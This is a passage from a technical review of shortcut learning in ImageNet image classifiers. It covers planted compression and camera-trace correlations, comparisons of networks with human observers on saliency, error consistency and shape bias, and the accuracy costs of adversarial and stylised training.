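1. Combine 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two forms of chroma subsampling, which gives 22 settings.
2. Assign one of the 22 settings to each of the 1,000 classes at random.
3. Recompress every training image. With probability $p$, use the setting assigned to its class, and otherwise pick a setting at random.
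4. Train a new ResNet-50 on the result, and repeat with other values of $p$ between 0 and 100%.

In this design, Cramér's V roughly equals $p$, so it is about 0.1 when $p$ is 10% and 0.8 when $p$ is 80%. The value that occurs naturally in ImageNet-1k corresponds to a $p$ of about 5%.

The setting alone is a poor predictor of the class, even when $p$ is 100%. About 45 classes share each setting, so a classifier using only the setting could get at most 2.2% of images right. But the setting can be very useful when combined with visible features. If the visible features narrow the class down to two similar breeds of dog, the breeds will have different settings 95% of the time, and the setting then identifies the breed.

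Stojnić and colleagues tested each network on two versions of the ImageNet validation set. On the original images, which lack the planted association, accuracy did not drop noticeably from its level at $p = 0$ when the association in the training images was weak, but it fell further as the association became stronger. They recompressed the second version by the same rule as the training images, and accuracy on it rose with the strength of the association.

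The theory of shortcuts predicts this pattern. The result is also stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because every network had the same design and underlying photographs.

The experiment had linked only compression to the labels, but the representations of networks with strong planted associations also contained more information about resizing, the camera's maker and the aperture. All the networks picked up compression traces in their early layers. A network trained on the original images lost much of this information in its later layers, while one trained with a strong planted association kept it. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that networks with strong planted associations learn to use fine pixel detail in general. One practical benefit is that these networks were somewhat better at distinguishing generated images from photographs.

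The results were similar with two transformers in place of ResNet-50, and when the experimenters linked the labels to resizing instead of compression. In another version, only some classes had an assigned setting, but all the images in those classes used it. This seemed to have a stronger effect than the main version at the same percentage, probably because it creates a stronger association. Cramér's V is about 0.71 when half the classes are linked, compared with 0.5 when half the images of every class are linked.

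### Whether the natural association matters

The planted associations that clearly reduced accuracy were far stronger than the natural one in ImageNet-1k. Even a planted level of 10% would be about twice the natural value. The experiment shows that a network can use compression as a shortcut, but it gives little reason to think that compression adds much to ordinary ImageNet scores. The modest 2.7-point difference between the extreme arrangements supports the same conclusion.

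A few classes could have a strong association even if the average is low, as happened with the watermark on cartons, but there can't be many of them. If the settings were spread as evenly as in the planted experiment, two of the 1,000 classes would be enough to produce a value of about 0.045 if all the images in each class had the same setting.

Stojnić and colleagues do see signs that the natural association has an effect. A network trained on randomly recompressed images, with $p = 0$, revealed almost nothing about compression, while one trained on the original images revealed somewhat more. However, random recompression both breaks the association and shows the network a wide range of compression settings within every class, which could itself teach the network to ignore them.

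Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of the ImageNet classes made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and saved all the pictures with the same high-quality compression settings. The file settings could no longer predict the class, but the networks were still sensitive to compression and resizing. The difference between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements was 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator imitates traces in the photographs it learned from. A simpler possibility is that networks use fine detail for legitimate reasons and that compression and resizing disturb this detail, which would cause some sensitivity without any shortcut.

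Compression is also only one trace, and the measurements in ImageNet cover no others. Camera settings might be more closely associated with the labels.

### Camera settings in LAION

Evidence on cameras comes from LAION, the collection of captioned web images in which Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons. About 40 million images in a cleaned version still include their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings differed clearly between topics. Football pictures, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

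The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images each. One was a random sample, in which the association between an image's topic and its combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity had a Cramér's V of 0.255. They selected images for the other two sets to make this association stronger in one (0.396) and weaker in the other (0.166), then trained vision-language encoders on each set.

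Encoders trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera type and the least accurate on ImageNet. Those trained on the set with the weakest association were the most accurate and tended to be misled less. The natural association in this case is much stronger than the one for compression in ImageNet, though the two values describe different traces and categories.

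To strengthen the association between topic and camera settings, the researchers kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings. This also left less varied pictures of each topic, which could partly explain the lower accuracy. In addition, focal length isn't entirely invisible, since a long lens often visibly blurs the background.

### Making networks less sensitive

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders were less sensitive because they are trained on images with heavy random alterations. These alterations, called augmentations, train a network to give similar outputs for different versions of an image. When they trained a vision-language encoder with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale, its representations revealed much less about image processing, and the matching and mismatching arrangements affected it much less. But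 augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because some vision-language encoders reveal little about compression even without heavy augmentation.

Stojnić and colleagues tried the same three augmentations on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k images. Blurring alone made the network less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras, while combining the augmentations reduced both. To correct networks that were already trained, they added one linear layer after the representation. They alternated between training a small classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output and training the layer to make that classifier fail while keeping the output close to the original representation.

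The next table gives the accuracy on ordinary validation images, judged by the most similar training images, and the gap between favourable and unfavourable arrangements.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Compression gap (points) | Resizing gap (points) | Camera gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentations | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
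| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only against compression, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and cameras. Each remedy lowered accuracy by about a point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7 points. We would expect a loss if the traces had helped on ordinary images, but greyscale conversion and blurring also make a network rely less on colour and detail that people can see. The added layer may also discard useful information. The loss is therefore more plausibly an upper limit on the traces' contribution than an estimate of it.

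The extra augmentations raised accuracy on shifted tests, from 44.2% to 45.0% on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. For large released encoders, the added layer kept accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images the same or raised it slightly, so the small loss isn't universal. The layer often raised accuracy on the shifted tests too, especially for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

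### Telling which dataset an image came from

Experiments on compression and cameras cover only traces that someone has thought to measure. Torralba and Efros introduced a broader test in 2011, "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier predicts which collection an image came from. The classifier can use any systematic difference between the collections, visible or not. This matters for ImageNet because pictures of one class may come largely from one kind of website, as many of the watermarked cartons apparently did, and traces of the source would then predict the class. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), even simple classifiers could tell the early datasets apart from basic summaries of an image, such as the directions of its edges.

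Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they replaced DataComp with ImageNet, accuracy rose to 92.7%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original three collections.

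To check that the network hadn't merely memorised its training images, Liu and He split a single collection into three random parts. A network could memorise which part each training image belonged to if there weren't too many images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Its success with the real collections must therefore come from differences between them.

People found the task hard, averaging 45.4% accuracy. The 20 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, classified 100 images each and could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Only two scored above 50%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the others. Some cues the volunteers mentioned, such as white backgrounds in DataComp, were real but applied to only some of the images.

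The 39-point gap could come from faint differences in subject matter that a person would miss, rather than from invisible traces. The network had three million examples to learn from, while the volunteers could look at only a small fraction of them. The network's representations also contained some information about objects. A linear classifier trained on them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for one trained on representations from a network with random settings.

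To test for invisible traces, Liu and He trained new networks after damaging both the training and test images in ways that should disrupt compression marks. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blurring, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.4% after they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They conclude that such traces are not the main reason for the network's success.

That conclusion seems right about how much information remains without the traces. But it doesn't show how much the original network used them, because a network trained on blurred images can learn other cues instead.

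## Comparisons with human observers

Tests with watermarks, bird feeders or compression settings measure how a network responds to one cue. But the prediction about accuracy concerns networks that use the same features as people, and checking whether a network does so requires data from people. Researchers have compared people and networks on the same pictures in three main ways: which regions matter to each, which pictures each gets wrong, and whether each follows shape or texture when the two disagree.

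### Maps of the regions people find useful

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet pictures. Much of their human data came from two online games in which a player marks the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas until a partner names the object. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and the network VGG16 in ClickMe, which covers 196,499 other images. The share of players who marked each pixel gives a map of what people find important. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and left out the background.

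For the networks, Fel and colleagues used saliency maps, which record how strongly the network's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They scored alignment on the ImageNet validation images in ClickMe:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{average of } \rho(\text{human map}, \text{network map})}{0.66}$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The divisor is the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means the network's map correlates with the players' map as strongly as maps from two halves of the players correlate with each other on average.

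The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, had an alignment of only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, had a top-1 accuracy of 85.8% and an alignment of 22%. BagNet33, a network that can only combine evidence from small patches, also had an alignment of 22% but an accuracy of 63%, so alignment doesn't fall with accuracy over the whole range.

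All these scores are low. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture, and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map. The decline also appeared with the Clicktionary maps, and it persisted when they shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so a mismatch in fine detail doesn't explain it.

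Two observers can rely on the same region but use it differently. In a test of this, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a greyscale picture showed an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the object against a scrambled background, starting with the parts that Clicktionary players had found most important. Fel and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the object was visible. More accurate networks were again less aligned with people, and BagNet33 was the most aligned.

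The paper describes the three datasets as independent, but the pictures in the speeded test were built from Clicktionary maps. The networks also rank differently on each dataset. Across networks, alignment on ClickMe correlated with alignment on Clicktionary at 0.77, but alignment on Clicktionary correlated with alignment on the speeded test at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. A network can evidently agree with people about which parts of an image matter without using those parts as people do.

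### What the maps miss

A saliency map depends on how the researcher computes it. For transformers, one can also trace the network's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the picture as it combines them. Fel and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) with a version trained to match human maps. By saliency, alignment with the human maps was 28.7% for the ordinary version and 72.6% for the version trained to match them. By attention, the correlations with the human maps were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.38. At least one of the two methods must therefore miss something important about how the networks differ or resemble each other.

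The human maps record what players chose to mark, which may not be what people use when they recognise a picture at a glance. In ClickMe, the players' partner was a network, VGG16, so they may have learned to mark whatever it responded to.

The most serious problem for the study of shortcuts is that importance maps show only location. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) distinguishes where a model looks from what it detects there. In carton images, a network that relies on the watermark and a person who sees the box could have very similar maps. Compression marks are spread over the whole picture, including regions people consider important, such as a dog's face. A network could therefore score well on ClickMe while using either watermarks or compression marks.

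### The trend since 2022

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the ClickMe comparison with more networks and smoothed saliency maps. An adversarially trained ResNet50 aligned best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. Alignment again dropped steeply among more accurate networks. DenseNet121 had come first in the 2022 comparison even though that comparison also included networks trained for robustness, so the choice of networks and the smoothing seem to affect the ranking. Adversarially trained networks tend to have cleaner saliency maps, which may give them an advantage on this measure.

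The same reversal occurs in comparisons with recordings from monkeys. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, measures how well a network's units predict the activity of neurons in a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. More accurate networks predicted the neurons better up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%, but worse beyond that. In a separate set of recordings, EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

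Linsley and colleagues think that newer networks use different strategies from primates, involving features such as backgrounds, overall image statistics and even labels in the picture. Their example maps show a vision transformer responding to watermarks and backgrounds, but examples can't establish how much of the decline is due to shortcuts. Fel and colleagues were more cautious in 2022. They considered it equally likely that the networks had become better than people at the task and that they were exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

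### The neural harmonizer

If human-like features had to cost accuracy, a network trained to match the human maps should score lower. Fel and colleagues tested this with a training method they call the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty for differing from the human map. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\|_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

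Here $g$ is the network's saliency map for a training image and $\phi$ is the human map from ClickMe. The penalty works as follows:

1. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, because players' clicks are not accurate to the pixel.
2. $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the pattern matters and not the overall strength.
3. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, which limits the comparison to the regions that are more important than average.
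4. The remaining difference between the two maps is added up over all the sizes.

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts. For training images without a human map, the network minimises only the other terms.

Fel and colleagues trained a VGG16, a ResNet50, a ViT and an EfficientNetB0 in this way and measured alignment on validation images whose maps they had not used in training. All four became much better aligned, and none lost accuracy. The ViT's alignment improved most, from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 became only slightly more accurate.

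The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, also resembled people more closely in the speeded animal test, which was not part of their training. This is good evidence that the way they classify had changed, as well as their saliency maps. The penalty rewards human-looking saliency maps, so the network might have learned only to produce those, and the ViT's unchanged attention maps are consistent with this possibility.

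The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in alignment, because it is meaningful only if the same training recipe gives the usual accuracy without the penalty. Fel and colleagues report checking this for ResNet50 and VGG16, but the largest gain was in the ViT, whose accuracy depends heavily on the recipe.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that human-like features must reduce accuracy, if "human-like" means relying on the same regions as people. The decline across finished networks is a correlation, and the harmonized networks don't follow it. This doesn't contradict the best-classifier argument, which concerns only ideal classifiers. The human maps give a real network extra information about which pixels are worth using.

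The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a network stops using its shortcuts. The penalty discourages reliance on the background, but a harmonized network can still use the watermark on a carton or fine patterns in a dog's fur. Testing harmonized networks on ImageNet-W would show whether they depend less on the watermark.

### Agreement on which pictures are hard

Another way to compare strategies ignores the inside of the network and looks only at its mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains why mistakes are the informative cases: people and networks get most pictures right, so their agreement on those says little about how they did it. Its measure, error consistency, is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

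$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the pictures if their errors were independent. If half of each observer's errors fall on the same pictures, the observers agree on 80%, and $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. If all their errors coincide, $\kappa$ is 1.

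The measure records only whether each answer is right, so if a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the main early study, compared 52 networks with 90 people in a laboratory. People make too few errors on clear photographs for a useful comparison, so the researchers used 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, and photographs that were rotated or had added noise. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. Participants then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog or chair.

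By 2021, the best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of these sets. They still made different errors from people, while networks of very different designs made strikingly similar errors to each other. Networks trained on far more images often made errors more like people's. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came close to people on all the measures.

Geirhos and colleagues suggested in that study that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two networks with the same design trained on different datasets should agree less than two networks with different designs trained on the same dataset. They found evidence for this pattern, but it would also appear if the networks shared legitimate features that people don't use.

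### Why accurate networks score low on error consistency

A network that makes far fewer errors than people can't make all the same errors. If a person is right on 80% of the pictures and a network on 98%, they can agree on at most 82%, which happens when the person also gets wrong every picture the network does. They would agree on 78.8% by chance, so $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.15.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit for the 2021 pictures. The highest possible error consistency with the human participants is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the limit falls to 0. This probably explains part of the 2021 results. Accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on the five sets of pictures where people were still more accurate than networks, but greater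 accuracy didn't bring more human-like errors on the 12 sets where networks had overtaken people.

A low score for a very accurate network is therefore weak evidence that it uses shortcuts. Superhuman accuracy doesn't require features that people don't use, although Wolff and colleagues believe it does and therefore consider the trade-off more fundamental. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, so a machine could beat them by using the same features with more time and fewer lapses of attention.

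Accuracy and human-like errors are only loosely related in recent models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the error consistency between people, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The median error consistency of the other 30 with people was 78% of the human value. Despite the paper's title, the more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like errors on this test (a rank correlation of 0.38).

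Silhouettes have no texture, background or watermark. A model that does well on them can recognise shapes, but it may still use other cues when a photograph contains them. According to *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), many models that make human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures no longer rank highly when the distortion is severe.

### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) introduced the best-known comparison of shape and texture cues. It used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People go by the shape and see a cat. A standard ResNet-50, which is a convolutional neural network (CNN) and so applies the same small filters across the whole picture, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and had no cat among its top three answers.

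The test has 1,200 such pictures from 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture decisions that follow shape:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People score 0.96. The ImageNet-trained networks of 2018 strongly favoured texture, although training on stylised images could change that. By 2021, vision transformers and networks trained on larger datasets had a higher shape bias than most standard networks but were still below people. Wolff and colleagues give more recent values, along with error consistency and average accuracy on the 17 sets of altered pictures:

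| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.91 | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP, and ViT-22B is a transformer with 22 billion parameters. Other researchers had adapted Imagen, an image generator, to classify pictures, and thought that learning to generate pictures might have made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking or blurring the pictures for OpenCLIP, without retraining it, brought its errors closer to people's than Imagen's were.

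They explain this by the limits of human sight. When a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, the eye and the first stages of the visual system filter out much of its fine detail, and the blur that worked best was close to this natural filter. On this account, people and networks differed in these experiments partly because the networks received detail that the participants didn't. People might use some of that detail if they had longer to look, so not all of it is invisible in the way that compression marks are.

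Blurring the test pictures lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 6 points. This fits the prediction that a network limited to the visual information people can use will score lower, but OpenCLIP had not been trained on blurred pictures. A network trained without fine detail might lose less accuracy.

The human reference value for error consistency also varies between studies. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports about 0.39 between people, and by that measure the blurred OpenCLIP would score almost as high as people do.

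A network with a high shape bias isn't necessarily good at recognising shapes, because the measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 12 pictures and gives answers that match neither in the other 1,188 has a perfect score. Blurring the pictures enough also raises an ordinary ResNet-101's score to 0.80, simply by destroying the texture.

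### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict pictures. The textures come with colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may be based on those instead. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the object's shape. Participants also answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

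They also distinguish bias from reliance. A conflict test measures bias, or which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while reliance is how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing. For example, a network might identify elephants equally well by skin or by outline but follow the skin when the two conflict. It would have a strong texture bias, yet removing the texture would not reduce its accuracy.

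Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 3 by 3 patches and shuffled them. A grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from an alphabetical list of names. The results are shares of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

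| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

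Shuffling the small patches leaves the texture within them intact, yet the basic ResNet50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet50s have the same design, so the large difference between them must come from training.

The first part of that conclusion is less secure, because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter much like the one in the experiment left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges that were absent from the networks' basic training. BagNet33 classifies 63% of ImageNet pictures correctly using patches of about the same size, so the patches contain far more information than the ResNet50 extracted from them, and the new edges probably caused some of its drop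 in accuracy.

Comparing observers within a column is safer. When texture was reduced, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet50 lost 20.5%, about ten times as much. So the network depends on texture more than people do, although texture may not be its most important cue. The original claim holds in this weaker form, at least for older training methods.

### Networks that pass one test and fail another

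None of these comparisons tests directly for shortcuts, so a network can do well in them and still rely on one. Adversarially trained networks lead the ClickMe comparison of Linsley and colleagues, and in the 2021 study shape bias rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training. Yet turning the pictures by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of these networks by 50%, and the adversarially trained networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested still confused bird feeders with hummingbirds. An average over many pictures can hide such a failure, because most pictures of hummingbirds don't show a feeder.

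CLIP is the closest model to people in Burgert and colleagues' table, and it was among the closest in 2021. But vision-language encoders like CLIP were also the most sensitive to compression and camera traces in Ramos and colleagues' experiments. Burgert and colleagues' test would hardly reveal this sensitivity, because it smooths every picture in the same way.

### How accurate people are on ImageNet

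Most of these experiments use either 16 broad categories or only two. People can name such objects almost perfectly, with 96.9% accuracy on Burgert and colleagues' unaltered pictures even at a glance. Human-like features are enough for these categories, so a model that gives up other cues should lose very little accuracy. A significant loss is more likely with ImageNet's 1,000 much finer classes.

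For those classes, Linsley and colleagues draw on a year-long experiment in which five people labelled 80% of the validation set, using corrected labels that accept any object in the picture. Of the several hundred networks they compared on these labels, 111 (30%) were as accurate as people, within the margin of error, and only four were more accurate, so human-like features are enough to match nearly all of them. A network with human-like features and a perfect memory could do better than people, who forget the names of breeds and make careless mistakes. The original labels are less favourable to people, because a network can learn which of several objects in a picture the dataset tends to name.

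## What happens to accuracy when training removes shortcuts

Comparisons with people suggest that human-like features are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but they don't show how much accuracy a given network would lose without its shortcuts. Researchers can measure this by training a network so that a cue no longer helps it, then comparing its accuracy on ordinary images with that of a normally trained network of the same design. The measured loss will be too small if most of the cue survives the training, and too large if the training also removes useful information.

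### Adversarial training

Adversarial training targets non-robust features. Ordinary training minimises the network's error on the training images, while adversarial training minimises its error on the worst version of each image within a small distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image with label $y$, $L$ is the error, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most that the change $\delta$ can move any colour value. Finding the exact worst change would take too long, so training approximates it:

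1. For every colour value in an image, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.
2. Move each value a small step in the harmful direction, and pull back any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few times.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its error on the altered image, keeping the original label.

A pattern that these small steps can reverse now points to the wrong label, so the network does better in training if it ignores the pattern. In the theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues, ignoring such patterns lowers accuracy by at least 4 percentage points, even with unlimited data.

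A real ResNet-50 can lose far more accuracy on ImageNet. The adversarially trained one that Neuhaus and colleagues searched for spurious features scored 57.4%, almost 19 points below the usual 76.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public benchmark that lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. They scored 8.5 points lower on average. The largest drop was 20.5 points, and one network scored 0.4 points higher.

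These losses don't directly measure how much invisible shortcuts contribute to accuracy, because some non-robust features may belong to the object. The network's task is also harder, since it must fit every altered version of an image as well as the original, and a small network may not be able to.

The loss of accuracy seems to be larger when classes are finer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of the same size, sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and RobustBench allows the same changes to both. Among networks for which Bunzel found an exact match, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that invisible patterns help most with fine distinctions, although CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class.

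### How far the cost has narrowed

The adversarially trained ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on ordinary images, those from 2020 averaged 60.3%, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Over the same period, the best ordinary network improved from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap between the average adversarially trained network and the best ordinary one fell from 25 points to under 14.

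Part of this progress comes from newer designs that are more accurate with any training, so the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself has probably fallen by less than 11 points. The ordinary networks in Bunzel's matched comparison used their original training recipes, which gives any robust network with a modern recipe an advantage. This may explain why one robust network came out ahead.

Extra training data can't explain much of the narrowing on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 networks used none. The comparison also doesn't cover networks from 2025 or 2026, because the newest entry in RobustBench as of July 2026 was from 2024.

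*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) separated the effects of model size and amount of training data across 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were noise, masks, added objects and changes of style, not the worst-case pixel changes used in adversarial training. The result suggests that model size matters more than data for robustness, but it doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy is lost.

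One transformer lost much less accuracy than the average, but its score with ordinary training was low for its design. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) quotes a survey in which a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, scored 75.7% with ordinary training and 73.4% with adversarial training. The ordinary ViT-B/16 that Li and colleagues tested scored 81.1%, and the loss from that score would be almost 8 points.

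### What robust features still miss

Adversarial training doesn't train a network to ignore cues that small pixel changes can't erase. One such cue is a white watermark at half opacity, which changes a mid-grey pixel by about 64 levels, 16 times the limit in RobustBench. Others are backgrounds and the bird feeders that still misled adversarially trained networks.

Adversarial training had mixed effects on ViT-B/16's accuracy on shifted tests. It raised accuracy on the renditions of ImageNet-R from 32.8% to 50.7%, but lowered it from 11.3% to 8.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. If the training had made the network's features human-like in general, accuracy should have risen on both. Zimmerli similarly found that adversarial training helped ResNet-50s with changes in structure but not in colour.

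Robust features resemble human ones in some respects. *MAME*, a study that uses people's responses to compare human and network perception, cites evidence that when someone alters an image to change a robust network's high-level features, people also see the category change. Its own experiments, however, found a mismatch in the early stages of processing. One possible reason, according to *MAME*, is that the filters in ResNet-50's first layer cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss gradual changes across the image. Adversarial training is therefore a poor stand-in for training on human-like features, and the accuracy lost in adversarial training is weak evidence of how much would be lost by training on human-like features.

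### Stylised training images

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer indicates the object, so a network has to learn other cues. A ResNet-50 trained only on such images scores 60.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, according to Li and colleagues, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training.

Some of that 16-point loss must come from the change in the images, so it supports the prediction less strongly than it first appears to. The network had never seen an unpainted photograph before the test, and such a mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.4% on photographs but only about 7% on stylised images. Repainting also changes colours and blurs small details, which people would use to tell a lemon from an orange or one breed of dog from another, and it alters texture, which is partly a legitimate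 cue.

Training on a mix of stylised and ordinary images removes much of the mismatch. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on such a mix. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 75.94%, compared with 76.39% when they retrained the layer on ordinary images alone.

The small loss is not very reassuring, because retraining the last layer on a mixture also changed the network little. Its accuracy on stylised images rose from about 7% to about 12%. The earlier layers had been trained on ordinary photographs and still passed on mainly the features that were useful for classifying them, including texture. Training only on stylised images reduces the reliance on texture much more, but it also lowers accuracy much more.

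Geirhos and Michaelis, who introduced these training images, claim in their paper's subtitle that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Given the 16-point loss, this can be true of ordinary ImageNet accuracy only if the network also trains on ordinary photographs.

### Why removing the watermark is nearly free

Li and colleagues report that retraining ResNet-50's last layer with random watermarks reduced its accuracy drop on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points and its Carton Gap from 30 to 14 points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.39% to 76.32%.

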